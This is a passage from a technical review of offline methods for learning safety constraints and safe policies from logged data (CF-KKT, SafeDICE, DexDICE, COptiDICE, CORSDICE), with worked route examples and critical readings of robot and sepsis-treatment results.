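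They also prove, under regularity conditions, that a small change in the dynamics model's weights moves the recovered threshold by a roughly proportional amount. This result is local, so it does not cover a model that is badly wrong.

### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

The maze experiments test whether CF-KKT can recover an unsafe region without prior information about its shape. Each of four mazes supplied about 30,000 permitted expert transitions, and the baselines also received 7,000 suboptimal ones that could include violations. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true unsafe regions, divided by the combined area they cover. Mean overlap was 0.707 for CF-KKT, 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an offline imitation method that Zhang and colleagues modified to produce an unsafe region.

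For every method, they counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe. The overlap therefore measures whether a method ranks positions correctly, not whether it sets the right threshold for calling a position unsafe. The fixed share also limits the score. If the true unsafe region filled 10% of the maze, a perfect ranking would score only 0.67.

A planner spent 4% to 9% of its time in the true unsafe region when it used the maps learned by CF-KKT, and 14% to 21% when it used those learned by ICSDICE. Its returns were slightly lower with CF-KKT in all four mazes, mostly because obeying the constraint reduces the return. In the Obstacle maze, for example, the planner's return was −55.6 with CF-KKT and −45.8 with ICSDICE, compared with −58.2 with the true map.

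The robot experiments use five MuJoCo tasks and the datasets from the ICSDICE study. CF-KKT learned its constraint from 50,000 expert transitions, while the baselines also had 200,000 suboptimal ones. The table gives the number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Task | Forbidden when | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed exceeds 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
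| BlockedAnt | summed speed of four joints exceeds 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| BlockedHopper | foot angle exceeds 0.3 either way | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| HalfCheetah | position is below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker | forward speed exceeds 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

CF-KKT also had a higher return than ICSDICE on BlockedAnt (2,449 against 2,265) and BlockedHopper (454 against 420), though the second difference is far smaller than the variation between seeds. Its return was lower on the other three, including 1,130 against 1,257 on the ant. SMODICE had 37.6 violations per episode on the walker, fewer than CF-KKT, but its return was much lower. The gap of 29 steps on HalfCheetah is only about 1.2 standard errors because results varied so much between seeds. On the ant and the walker, the reward increases with speed, which the constraint limits, so changes that raise the reward tend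 to break the constraint.

CF-KKT used unsafe data to train its policy, but not to learn its constraint. To keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair, Zhang and colleagues also trained the policies on the suboptimal transitions, after removing those that the learned constraint forbade. Between 23% and 74% of the suboptimal transitions violated the true constraint. Someone with only expert data could learn the constraint this way but would need another method to train a policy.

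Zhang and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves. ICSDICE is highly sensitive to its settings, so the size of the gap depends partly on how well they tuned it, and an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. They describe CF-KKT as not very sensitive to simulation length, but increasing the length from 24 to 48 steps raised violations on HalfCheetah from 54.3 to 80.2, almost the ICSDICE figure. A user who doesn't know the true constraint can't choose between the two lengths by counting violations.

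The reward matters even more. Replacing the true reward with a learned one raised violations to 89.4 on BlockedAnt and 133.5 on HalfCheetah, both higher than ICSDICE's with the true reward. Training the reward network to match the true reward's derivatives as well as its values reduced these figures to 67.0 and 51.1. This requires the true derivatives, which a hospital, for example, would not have.

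### Checking the simulated violations

The experimenters knew the true constraints, so they could check how many of the selected simulations violated them. The method never used these violation labels in training.

| Task | Simulations with a violation | States in violation | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100% | 85% | 87% | 81% |
| BlockedAnt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
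| BlockedHopper | 92% | 75% | 8% | 72% |
| HalfCheetah | 95% | 87% | 0% | 83% |
| Walker | 100% | 97% | 100% | 95% |

The figures support using long simulations for constraints on position or angle, which take several steps to break. They also suggest that averaging the cost over a whole simulation did limited harm on these tasks, since at least three-quarters of the states were actually forbidden.

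The check is a weaker test of model error, because it applies the true constraint to states the model predicted. A simulation that reaches a forbidden position by an impossible route still counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues also compare the violation rate only with that of the suboptimal dataset, which is lower on all five tasks, and not with that of the simulations the method rejected. On BlockedAnt, every selected simulation violates the constraint from its first step, so the noise alone may be enough to cause a violation, whatever the score.

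Further tests used each source of evidence alone. With only the simulated alternatives, the learned constraint rejected every suboptimal transition on all five tasks, and the policies earned almost no reward on HalfCheetah and the walker. With only the KKT conditions, the constraint was too permissive on four tasks, and it ranked states little better than chance on four. Using both worked best, although the learned constraint was still stricter than the true one on every task. It admitted 20% to 68% of the suboptimal transitions, depending on the task, compared with 26% to 77% for the true constraint.

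A policy can improve even when the method recovers the constraint poorly. On BlockedAnt, the method assigned a higher cost to a random forbidden state than to a random permitted one only 62% of the time (chance is 50%), yet violations fell by 81%. The filter may have helped mainly by removing transitions unlike the expert's, which has much the same effect as behaviour regularisation. A constraint learned this way may transfer poorly to a new task.

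### Learning limits from treatment histories

Fang and colleagues also generate unsafe behaviour with a learned model, for the sepsis records and for mechanical ventilation. Their Constraint Transformer drops the Markov assumption and lets the cost depend on the patient's earlier states and treatments, because a dose that is reasonable after a gradual increase may be dangerous as a sudden jump. Causal attention combines these records with learned weights and without using later ones. A further layer weights the steps of a trajectory by importance, so a few critical steps can account for most of its cost.

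The violations come from a generative world model, which learns from the records to produce whole sequences of patient states and treatments. Fang and colleagues prompt it with a high target reward and treat the resulting sequences as violating data. This resembles the CF-KKT selection rule but gives weaker evidence of a violation. CF-KKT compares two action sequences from the same starting state, whereas prompting for high reward may produce patients who recover well on ordinary treatment. When Fang and colleagues checked the generated data, most of the actions fell within the legal range. The method then relies on the step weights to identify the few harmful doses, and if they fail, it penalises normal care.

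Fang and colleagues report that the method captures unsafe states, reduces the probability of unsafe behaviour and yields treatment strategies that approximate lower mortality. The evidence all comes from stored records in MIMIC-III, and no patient was treated under the policy. The results were weaker in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how a policy would perform. The method did poorly on the doubly robust estimate, which combines a value model with reweighted records, and on the F1 score and the error in vasopressor doses.

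Fang and colleagues list the assumption of optimal experts as a limitation. In sepsis treatment, this assumption implies that a simulated treatment with a better predicted outcome than the physicians' must be unsafe. It could equally be a better treatment that the physicians had not tried, and the records alone are not enough to tell which.

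## Learning a safe policy without recovering a constraint

Someone who needs one safe policy for one task can skip recovering the constraint and label some of the data instead. The methods described so far had to use the reward that an expert gave up to work out which behaviour was forbidden. A reviewer who can pick out a few bad trajectories, or a few trustworthy ones, supplies that information directly, so the learner needs neither a reward function nor an optimal expert.

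### Subtracting the undesirable behaviour

*SafeDICE* needs only a small set of trajectories labelled as undesirable and a large unlabelled log. Such labels often exist already, for example as black-box recordings from crashed cars. The method assumes that the log mixes desirable and undesirable behaviour in unknown proportions:

d(s, a) = (1 − α) d_good(s, a) + α d_bad(s, a)

Here d is the log's occupancy measure and α is the undesirable share. Solving for the desirable part gives

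d_good(s, a) = [ d(s, a) − α d_bad(s, a) ] / (1 − α)

The log provides d and the labelled trajectories provide d_bad, so only α is unknown. SafeDICE sets α to the smallest value of d/d_bad over all pairs, which is the largest multiple of d_bad it can subtract from d without making some occupancy negative. It estimates the ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish the labelled records from the log.

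Suppose 10% of the decisions in a treatment log are undesirable, and each decision is a choice between three doses:

| Dose | Undesirable part | Whole log | Log divided by undesirable | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 46% | 4.6 | 50% |
| Medium | 30% | 48% | 1.6 | 50% |
| High | 60% | 6% | 0.1 | 0% |

The smallest ratio is 0.1, which is the true share. Subtracting that much removes every high dose but keeps most of the medium doses, even though the undesirable treatments also included medium doses.

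With exact occupancies, the estimate of α is never too low, but it can be too high. If good physicians sometimes gave a high dose for a sound reason, the method would remove those doses as well. SafeDICE proves that the error is small if some state-action pair is much rarer in desirable behaviour than in undesirable behaviour. If that pair is at most ε times as common in desirable behaviour, the paper's bound on the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) is ε/(1 + ε). The proof has a sign error, and correcting it gives a bound of ε, which is nearly the same when ε is small.

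Classifier error is more dangerous. Because the method takes a minimum, a single pair that the classifier wrongly scores as typical of bad behaviour can lower the estimate of α. If the estimate fell to 0.05 in this example, high doses would still make up about 3% of what remains.

SafeDICE then looks for the achievable occupancy measure closest to d_good, using a derivation like that of ICSDICE. This gives each logged record a weight, and the policy learns to copy the logged actions in proportion to their weights. Pushing the policy as far as possible from the bad data would be simpler, but the KL divergence has no upper limit, so training could keep increasing it indefinitely.

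SafeDICE had lower costs than four alternatives on nearly every safety measure in tests on three tasks from a suite of real-world control problems and two from Safety Gym, a benchmark of robot navigation with hazards. On the walking task, its lead grew as the number of labelled trajectories fell from 50 to 5. In the real-world suite, however, the safe and unsafe policies that generated the data both earned high returns, so the behaviour left after removing the unsafe part still performed well. On the Safety Gym task of pressing buttons, the safe policy earned relatively low returns, and so did SafeDICE.

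The four-route example shows why. If the labelled trajectories all follow route A, the method subtracts A's 2% and leaves 59% B and 41% C. The mean return falls from 7.24 to 7.18 because the method does not favour B over C.

### Combining safe and fast demonstrations

*DexDICE* adds information about performance by using a set of fast demonstrations, which may be unsafe, alongside a set of safe ones, which may be slow. It also uses a large unlabelled log that contains both sets and shows where actions lead. The policy should imitate the fast demonstrators as closely as it can without doing anything the safe demonstrators never did.

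Let d_F and d_S be the occupancy measures of the fast and safe demonstrators. The problem is:

minimise KL(ρ ‖ d_F) subject to ρ(s, a) = 0 wherever d_S(s, a) = 0

and to the Bellman flow condition. The set of pairs where d_S is positive is the support of the safe demonstrations. To handle this limit, DexDICE defines an indicator 1_S(s, a), equal to 1 inside the support and 0 outside, and requires the policy's total occupancy inside to equal 1. A multiplier λ enforces this requirement, and the multipliers v(s) enforce the flow condition as before. The density ratio between the policy and the log is then

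w(s, a) = exp( ln[ d_F(s, a) / d(s, a) ] + λ 1_S(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s) − 1 )

The first term replaces the reward and is large for pairs that are more common among the fast demonstrators than in the log. The second term multiplies the weight of every pair inside the support by e^λ relative to pairs outside it. As in SafeDICE, the policy then learns to copy logged actions according to these weights.

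An exponential never reaches zero, so no finite λ excludes a pair completely. Suppose the fast demonstrators take A on 60% of trips, B on 30% and C on 10%, while the safe ones take only B and C. In the solution, A still accounts for 1% of trips with λ = 5 and less than 0.01% with λ = 10.

#### Estimating the support

The learner has only samples from the safe demonstrators, so it must decide which other pairs count as inside their support. DexDICE trains one classifier to distinguish safe records from the log and another to distinguish fast records from it. The first classifier's output gives an estimate of d_S/d. The method accepts a pair if this ratio reaches a threshold, set so that less than a fraction κ of the safe demonstrations' pairs fall below it. The main experiments use κ = 0.01, so the method rejects fewer than 1% of those pairs.

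Comparing safe records with the log requires no labelled unsafe data. If the log is a mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour, d_S/d ranks pairs in the same order as their relative likelihood under safe versus unsafe behaviour. The mixing proportion affects only where to set the threshold.

On 8 of 11 tasks, the classifier ranked pairs better than four standard methods of detecting unfamiliar data. Its chance of ranking a safe pair above an unsafe one ranged from 64% to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the lower end, the estimated boundary must be wrong in many places.

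### Support limits and frequency matching

Earlier imitation methods used a penalty for departing from the reference data's frequencies. Applied to the safe demonstrations, such a penalty discourages a safe action merely because the safe demonstrators seldom chose it. Suppose they take B on 10% of trips and C on 90%:

| Behaviour | A | B | C | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrators | 60% | 30% | 10% | 9.0 |
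| Safe demonstrators | 0% | 10% | 90% | 6.2 |
| Support limit | 0% | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| Frequency matching, equal weights | 0% | 37% | 63% | 6.7 |

The support limit removes A and keeps the fast demonstrators' three-to-one preference for B over C. Frequency matching also copies the safe demonstrators' habit of taking C.

Putting less weight on the safe frequencies raises the mean return, to 7.4 at a weight of 0.1, but this works only if the estimate of A's share among the safe demonstrators is exactly zero. If a classifier estimates that share at 0.1%, the policy takes A on 46% of trips, compared with 5% at equal weights. Lowering the weight therefore makes the policy faster but more sensitive to small estimation errors.

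The DexDICE paper compared the two rules on grids small enough to solve exactly, with 50 random layouts of unsafe zones. The support limit kept returns high and costs low as demonstration quality varied. Frequency matching earned lower returns when the safe demonstrator performed badly.

*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) takes a middle course, with a penalty that is zero as long as no density ratio exceeds a bound β. In the table, the support-limit solution takes B 7.5 times as often as the safe demonstrators do, so it would incur no penalty with β = 8 but would incur one with β = 3. Yu and colleagues apply the bound to a log of poor data, not to safety, and report an average improvement of over 30% on the best earlier method across 22 settings. For safety, such a bound has an advantage over a pure support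 limit because it restricts how often the policy may repeat an action that is acceptable only in moderation.

### What Theorem 3 guarantees

DexDICE comes with a guarantee that an ideal policy confined to the estimated support never enters the unsafe region. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ under these conditions:

- No pair in the safe demonstrations is actually unsafe.
- The pairs that set the threshold are independent draws from the safe demonstrators' behaviour.
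- The classifier's score is within ε of the ideal score d_S/(d_S + d) for every pair, except with probability at most δ/2.
- The policy visits only pairs that the log covers, and its density ratio has an upper bound.
- Safe pairs that occur often enough have ideal scores of at least μ, where μ is more than 2ε.
- κ > κ₀ + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), where n is the number of safe pairs and κ₀ is the share of safe behaviour with an ideal score of μ or less.

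In the proof, a pair that safe demonstrators never visit has an ideal score of exactly 0, so its estimated score is at most ε. The last two conditions put the threshold above ε, which excludes every such pair. A moderately inaccurate classifier can therefore still give an exact result if its error is small compared with the gap between safe and unsafe scores.

The conditions are hard to meet in practice. With κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the last condition requires about 18,400 independent safe pairs even if κ₀ is zero. The main benchmark uses ten safe trajectories, so each would need more than 1,800 steps to reach that total, and neighbouring steps are not independent.

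The theorem also covers only the ideal policy. The trained policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, which gives every action some probability, including actions outside the support. Moving each proposed action to the nearest acceptable one before the robot carries it out reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the robot may reach states with no acceptable action.

### Benchmark and robot results

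The DexDICE benchmark consists of 38 tasks from DSRL. For each task, it includes ten trajectories drawn at random from those with a total cost below a limit, ten drawn at random from those with high returns, and the whole dataset as the unlabelled log. The closest comparison is with DemoDICE, which matches frequencies. One version of DemoDICE reweights the whole log, and another reweights only the safe demonstrations. The table gives returns on a scale from 0 to 1 for the three families of tasks, in the order Safety Gymnasium, Bullet Safety Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive.

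| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Tasks with the best safe return | Average returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the fast demonstrations | 5 | 1 | 0.46 / 0.57 / 0.76 |
| DemoDICE, whole log | 12 | 5 | 0.47 / 0.63 / 0.71 |
| DemoDICE, safe data only | 32 | 9 | 0.27 / 0.46 / 0.33 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 | 0.37 / 0.59 / 0.50 |

DemoDICE trained on the whole log with a penalty weight of 0.1 exceeded the limit on most tasks, as the example with a weak penalty would suggest. The version trained only on safe data stayed within the limit on one more task than DexDICE but earned less reward. The support limit therefore offers a better compromise between reward and safety, though it is not the safest option.

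These tasks violate the theorem's requirement that every safe pair be harmless. A trajectory counted as safe if its total cost stayed below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so it could include steps that incurred cost. A policy restricted to the same pairs could repeat those steps more often and exceed the limit, just as it could cross the risky junction more often than the experts, who cross it on only 10% of trips.

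In a further comparison, ICSDICE broke the limit on 22 of the 38 tasks, SafeDICE on 20 and *COptiDICE* on 19. The comparison puts ICSDICE at a disadvantage because it assumes its expert is optimal under a hard constraint. Here its expert data were the safe demonstrations, and by design only about a tenth of the safe trajectories had high returns. The published table for this comparison also gives DexDICE the best κ for each task, chosen after seeing the evaluation results. This raises the number of tasks on which DexDICE stays within the limit from 31 to 36, but an offline user could not choose κ that way.

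Tests on six tasks varied the amount and quality of the data. With ten fast demonstrations, DexDICE stayed safe when given 6 to 20 safe demonstrations, but did poorly with only 2, which were too few to estimate the safe support. It still worked when most of the safe demonstrations were slow. It failed when only 5% of the fast demonstrations were safe, because the two sets then overlapped too little. With no overlap, the KL divergence between any policy inside the safe support and the fast demonstrators' policy is infinite, so the problem has no useful solution.

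The robot experiment used a wheeled robot that had to drive around two obstacles. One operator steered it by joystick 114 times, including ten fast runs and ten careful ones. Each method then had ten trials:

| Method | Reached the goal | Average time | Time too close to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the careful runs | 8 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| Copying only records inside the support | 6 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
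| DemoDICE, whole log | 8 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| DexDICE | 10 | 16.9 s | 0.00% |

The robot trained to copy careful runs did not drive carefully, probably because small errors took it to places where the operator had never driven. DexDICE did best, succeeding ten times in a row, but its failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and the difference between 10 and 8 successes could easily be chance.

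### When the log does not cover the expert

All these methods reweight a log, so they cannot reproduce an expert whose actions are missing from it. DexDICE avoids this by adding both sets of demonstrations to the log. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* builds a similar idea into the objective of its method, ReDICE, which combines expert and imperfect data into a mixture. The paper states that this removes the coverage requirement without changing the goal of matching the expert.

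A mixture helps because it keeps the occupancy ratio bounded. The ratio of the expert's occupancy to the log's is infinite for any action that the expert takes but the log never contains, whereas if half of the reference data comes from the expert, the ratio is at most 2. The group reports better policies than earlier methods on standard robotics benchmarks and a real maritime navigation task, especially with few expert demonstrations.

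ReDICE suits a user who has only a small amount of data from an expert who acts safely and performs well. It has no separate safety limit, so it will also copy any safety violations the expert commits.

### Whether to recover a constraint at all

The DexDICE group objects to inferring a cost function as an intermediate step because many cost functions fit the same demonstrations. This makes the problem ill-posed, and a policy trained against one of those functions depends on an arbitrary choice. The group adds that many methods that infer a cost function also need a reward.

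The point about ambiguity is correct, as the count of 36 possible constraints on the four routes showed, but DexDICE also selects a constraint implicitly. The DexDICE paper notes that confining a policy to the safe support is equivalent to a hard constraint with zero cost inside the support and positive cost outside it. This is a pessimistic constraint based on the safe demonstrators instead of an expert. It can be less restrictive than one based on an optimal expert, because slow demonstrators visit more places. For example, safe trips along C show that c1 and c2 are allowed. The constraint still forbids any harmless cell that the safe demonstrators did not enter.

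An explicit constraint is useful because people can inspect it and reuse it with a new reward. A physician can check the inferred dose limit for a particular kind of patient and reject it if it is wrong. A policy gives only the dose it would choose, not whether a higher one would be dangerous or just unusual. If C's return rises to 12, a planner whose constraint allows C will switch to it, but the DexDICE policy will keep taking B on 75% of trips until someone collects new fast demonstrations.

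A user could keep DexDICE's support classifier and train a new policy inside the same limit, which narrows the difference. DexDICE has an advantage when the rule changes but the task stays the same, because the user only has to replace the safe demonstrations.

| Data available | Purpose | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| A few labelled violations and a log of otherwise good behaviour | one policy | SafeDICE |
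| Separate safe and fast demonstrations that overlap, no reward | one policy, or the same task under changing rules | DexDICE |
| A few demonstrations from a safe, capable expert and a poor log | one policy | ReDICE |
| A trusted reward, near-optimal experts and logged violations with higher returns | new tasks, or review by people | an inferred constraint |

The sepsis records do not clearly fit any row. Their reward is uncertain, which counts against inferring a constraint, but labelling them would also be difficult. A patient can die despite safe treatment or recover despite an unsafe dose, and Theorem 3 would require every dose before a recovery to be safe.

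## Setting the caution of the policy and the caution of the constraint

An analyst who infers a constraint from logged data must set two kinds of caution. Policy caution determines how closely the learned policy must follow the logged behaviour. In distribution correction, it is the weight β on the divergence penalty. Constraint caution determines how broadly the constraint forbids behaviour that the expert never showed. It ranges from the minimal constraint to the pessimistic one, and the analyst sets it through a sparsity penalty, a stopping threshold or the cut-off above which a cost counts as a prohibition.

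Policy caution and constraint caution are easy to confuse because both keep an agent close to familiar behaviour. Policy caution guards against overestimating the value of actions that the log has little data on. It ties the agent to everything in the log, including violations, and ends with the training run. Constraint caution guards against missing real prohibitions that left no evidence in the log. It ties the agent to the expert alone, and it may outlast the training run if someone reuses the constraint elsewhere.

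### Policy caution can hide a violation

In the four-route example, the expert takes B, route A contains a forbidden cell, and nobody ever logged D, which contains another. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best distribution had a mean return of 8.24. That is more than the expert's 8, so it had to contain a violation. For any weight β, each route's share of the solution is proportional to its logged share times exp(return/β). With β = 4, this gives:

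| Route | Return | Logged share | exp(return/4) | Product | Share of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.02 | 12.18 | 0.244 | 0.0385 |
| B | 8 | 0.58 | 7.39 | 4.286 | 0.6779 |
| C | 6 | 0.40 | 4.48 | 1.793 | 0.2836 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 6.32. The mean return is 0.0385 × 10 + 0.6779 × 8 + 0.2836 × 6 = 7.51, which is below the expert's 8. There is no longer a superior distribution, so the method has no basis for putting a cost on A. The log still contains the same trips along A with returns of 10, and only the penalty has changed.

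The evidence disappears if the weight β is too high. A returns 2 more than the expert and C returns 2 less, so the mean return exceeds the expert's 8 only if A's share of the solution is larger than C's. C's share of the log is 20 times A's, so exp(4/β) must exceed 20, which means β must be below about 1.335. Very low weights make reward errors matter more. At β = 0.5 the mean return is 9.29, but 65% of the solution comes from the few trips along A, so a wrong reward on one of them matters even more than at β = 1.

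An analyst who skips the check on the mean return may forbid the wrong cells. At weight 1 and a charge of 0.05, the simplified sparsity rule from the section on distribution correction forbade only the cells on A. At weight 4, each cell's share of the solution exceeds the expert's by 0.019 on A and 0.142 on C. The same charge then forbids the harmless cells on C and leaves A open. No other charge would forbid A alone, so adjusting the caution of the constraint can't make up for too much caution in the policy.

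Experiments support the part of this argument about the fall in return. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compares offline algorithms on small random problems, with results averaged over 300 runs. Returns generally rose as the penalty grew from a low level, then fell once it was strong enough to pull the policy towards the poor behaviour in the data. Those problems had no hidden constraint, so they do not show how often a strong penalty would hide one.

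Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, object that such methods find the best distribution near the log instead of the best one the log can support. Their method solves the penalised problem, removes the records that received zero weight, and solves it again on the rest. They describe this as replacing the log's distribution with the previous solution. If we make that replacement exactly in the four-route example, with a KL penalty of weight 4, the mean return rises from 7.51 in the first round to 7.76 in the second, just above 8 in the third and 8.24 in the fourth. Four rounds at weight 4 give the same answer as one round at weight 1, because the exponentials multiply. Repetition therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty. That helps when the aim is to find violations, but a policy that will be used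 loses as much protection as it would under the lower penalty.

### Policy caution can mask a missing constraint

Suppose the analyst uses weight 1, detects the violation on A and forbids a2, which happens to be the right cell. This minimal constraint leaves d1 open. A new policy with the same penalty takes B on 91% of trips and C on 9%, and never breaks a rule. But it avoids D only because there are no records of D to reweight. Under the same constraint, an agent free to explore will find D and cross d1.

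The absence of violations is therefore due to the constraint and the penalty together. To separate their effects, the analyst can train a second policy with the same penalty but no constraint. The second policy takes A on 19% of trips, so the constraint makes a difference on A. Neither policy ever takes D, so the absence of violations there is no evidence that the constraint covers D. The analyst can check any region this way by comparing how often the two policies go there.

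Staying close to the log can replace a constraint only if the logged behaviour was safe. At weight 4 with no constraint, the policy takes A on 3.9% of trips, almost twice the log's 2%. *COptiDICE* reports an experiment with known costs on 10,000 random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. Each problem had between 10 and 2,000 trajectories, collected by a logging policy with a cost of either 0.09 or 0.11.

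When the logging policy stayed within the limit, methods that stayed close to the log earned more reward than that policy. They also violated the limit less than a planner that relied on a model fitted to the log. That planner violated the limit badly when the log was small, and didn't improve the reward. Staying close to the log led to severe violations when the logging policy itself exceeded the limit. In that case, only the full version of *COptiDICE*, which also uses a cautious estimate of cost, generally stayed within the limit.

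### When the two kinds of caution add up

Now suppose that in a new task, route C, which is safe, has a return of 11 and the other returns are unchanged. The table gives the mean return for each combination of policy caution and constraint caution. The minimal constraint forbids a2, and the pessimistic one forbids every cell outside B.

| Policy | Minimal constraint, original task | Minimal constraint, C returns 11 | Pessimistic constraint, either task |
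|---|---|---|---|
| Free to explore | 9, all on D (a violation) | 11, all on C | 8, all on B |
| Penalty of weight 1 | 7.83, with 9% on C | 10.80, with 93% on C | 8, all on B |
| Penalty of weight 4 | 7.41, with 29% on C | 9.78, with 59% on C | 8, all on B |

In the new task, a penalty of weight 4 reduces the return from 11 to 9.78 because it keeps the policy partly on B. The pessimistic constraint reduces it by another 1.78, to 8, because it forbids C. Weakening the penalty won't raise the return until the constraint changes, which someone who sees only the final 8 could miss.

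A more cautious constraint can increase a policy's reward. In the original task, a policy with a penalty gets more reward under the pessimistic constraint than under the minimal one, because the pessimistic constraint removes the poor trips along C that the penalty would otherwise preserve.

The gain from the minimal constraint in the new task also depends on C being safe, which the log cannot establish. If there is a 10% chance that C is forbidden, switching from B to C has a 90% chance of gaining 3, or 2.7 on average. The switch is then worthwhile only if a violation would leave the agent less than 27 worse off than taking B. If the constraint is truly hard, no gain justifies risking a violation, and choosing C requires evidence that it is safe, either from another task or from someone who knows the rule.

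### Cautious estimates of total cost

An analyst with a cost budget can also add caution without forbidding any more actions, by overestimating the policy's total cost. *COptiDICE* sets this overestimate separately from the penalty on distance from the log. It treats cost more cautiously than reward on the grounds that errors in reward often do little harm as long as better actions still rank above worse ones. An error in cost matters directly because the method compares the estimate with a fixed limit.

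The overestimate comes from the unfavourable reweighting of the log described earlier, and a chosen radius limits the KL divergence between the reweighted log and the original. Suppose a policy makes a single decision, its action probabilities match those in the log, and 10% of the records have a cost of 1. The estimated cost rises from 0.10 to about 0.145 with a radius of 0.01, and to about 0.207 with a radius of 0.05, so the policy meets a limit of 0.15 only with the smaller radius. A larger log justifies a smaller radius. CoinDICE, the earlier method that inspired the bound, divides a constant by the number of records to get a radius with a stated confidence level.

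In simulated control tasks where 80% of the logged trajectories were safe, the version without the overestimate frequently broke the limit. Adding the overestimate made the policies more reliable, and they still earned significantly more reward than plain imitation of the log. A larger radius made the policies more conservative, as expected. When only 20% of the trajectories were safe, the version without the overestimate violated the limit severely, and the full version again did better.

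In all these experiments, the designer supplied the cost function. The overestimate helps much less when the cost function is inferred, because reweighting records can't raise the cost of an action whose learned cost is zero. In the four-route example, the minimal constraint gives every cell on B, C and D a cost of zero, so the estimated cost of a policy that uses only those routes stays at zero whatever the radius.

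### Updates that misestimate cost

The return check used in constraint inference and the cost estimate both depend on correct density ratios, which some popular training methods do not produce. The advantage in distribution correction depends on the values v of the current and next states. A full gradient update adjusts both values at once, but the two adjustments conflict, which slows learning in large problems. A semi-gradient update avoids the conflict by holding the next state's value fixed. Methods that use semi-gradient updates have achieved some of the best returns in offline reinforcement learning.

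The price is that v no longer enforces the Bellman flow condition. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that the resulting weights satisfy a different condition in each state:

Σₐ w(s, a) π_D(a | s) = 1

Here π_D is the logged policy. These weights are policy corrections, which compare how often the learned policy and the logged policy choose an action in a given state, but not how often each policy reaches that state. Xu and colleagues reached the same result independently.

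Suppose 10% of logged trips turn into a side street, where half the drivers speed. A learned policy turns into that street on every trip and speeds there as often as the logged drivers did, so it speeds on half its trips. Its policy corrections in the side street all equal 1, because it chooses actions there in the same proportions as the log. Weighting the records by these corrections gives the log's rate of speeding, 5% of trips. The true density ratio in the side street is 10, which gives the correct figure of 50%. With a budget of 10%, a method using policy corrections would accept this policy even though it exceeds the budget fivefold.

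The same mistake would affect the comparison with the expert, because the solution's mean return is also a weighted sum over the log. The four-route example cannot show this because it involves only one choice, which makes the two kinds of ratio equal.

The remedy is to solve a second problem, which takes the policy corrections as given and finds how often the policy visits each state relative to the logged data. Multiplying this ratio by the policy correction gives the density ratio for each state-action pair. On three simulated robots, the typical error in estimated return was between 88 and 112 with policy corrections alone, and between 9 and 26 with the density ratios.

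CORSDICE, the constrained method built on this conversion, stayed within the cost limit on all 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark. Its average cost in the three families of tasks was 71%, 77% and 85% of the limit. COptiDICE, which uses full gradients and a cautious cost estimate, averaged 178%, 147% and 158% in the same comparison, with somewhat higher returns. The group that developed CORSDICE ran this comparison, which used known costs. Still, accurate density ratios clearly matter, and a cautious cost estimate does not guarantee that a policy stays within its limit.

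### From a learned constraint to a policy

Once there is a constraint, the analyst still has to train a policy that respects it. Zhang and colleagues use a procedure that they took from Quan and colleagues:

1. Apply the learned cost function to the next state in each record, and drop the record if the cost is positive.
2. Train a value function on the remaining records.
3. Train the policy to copy the remaining actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage.

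The last step chooses the policy that maximises

Σ w(s, a) ln π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the remaining records and w grows with the advantage. In *COptiDICE*, w is the density ratio. With a small number of actions, the ratios give the action probabilities directly, but with continuous actions the normalising constant is too hard to compute, and weighted copying takes its place.

This procedure reduces coverage twice. The filter removes the flagged records, and the weighting then concentrates training on the remaining records with the highest advantage. A pessimistic constraint removes the most records; in a four-route log of 200 trips, it would remove all 80 trips along C. If C later returned 11 and the analyst relaxed the constraint, a policy trained on the filtered log would still not have learned to drive that route. The analyst should therefore keep the original log and filter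 it again for each task.

#### Broken trajectories

Filtering out single transitions also breaks up trajectories, an effect Xu and colleagues describe for datasets filtered by weight. The value estimate for each transition depends on the value of the next one. When a method removes that next transition, learning algorithms tend to overestimate the missing value.

Route A shows how this could make a correct constraint fail. If the constraint forbids a2, the filter drops the step from a1 into a2 but keeps the step from the start into a1, because a1 is allowed. No remaining record shows what happens after a1, so the value of a1 is an extrapolation. If that value exceeds 8, the policy will learn to enter a1, where it has no logged action to copy. If the constraint had wrongly forbidden a1 instead, the filter would have removed the step into a1 and avoided the problem.

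A simple repair is to find states where every logged exit is forbidden, drop the steps that lead into them, and repeat until none remain. The analyst should do this only in the training data for the current policy, because adding a1 to the saved constraint would rule out a future task whose goal is next to a1.

#### Averaging safe actions

Weighted copying can also produce an unsafe action from safe records. Many methods represent the policy as a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If half the retained records steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the best-fitting peak lies in the middle, and the policy drives straight at the obstacle. Xu and colleagues note that single-peaked policies have this weakness when suboptimal transitions keep some weight. A mixture of several normal distributions, which *COptiDICE* uses, can represent left and right as separate choices.

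### A procedure for setting both

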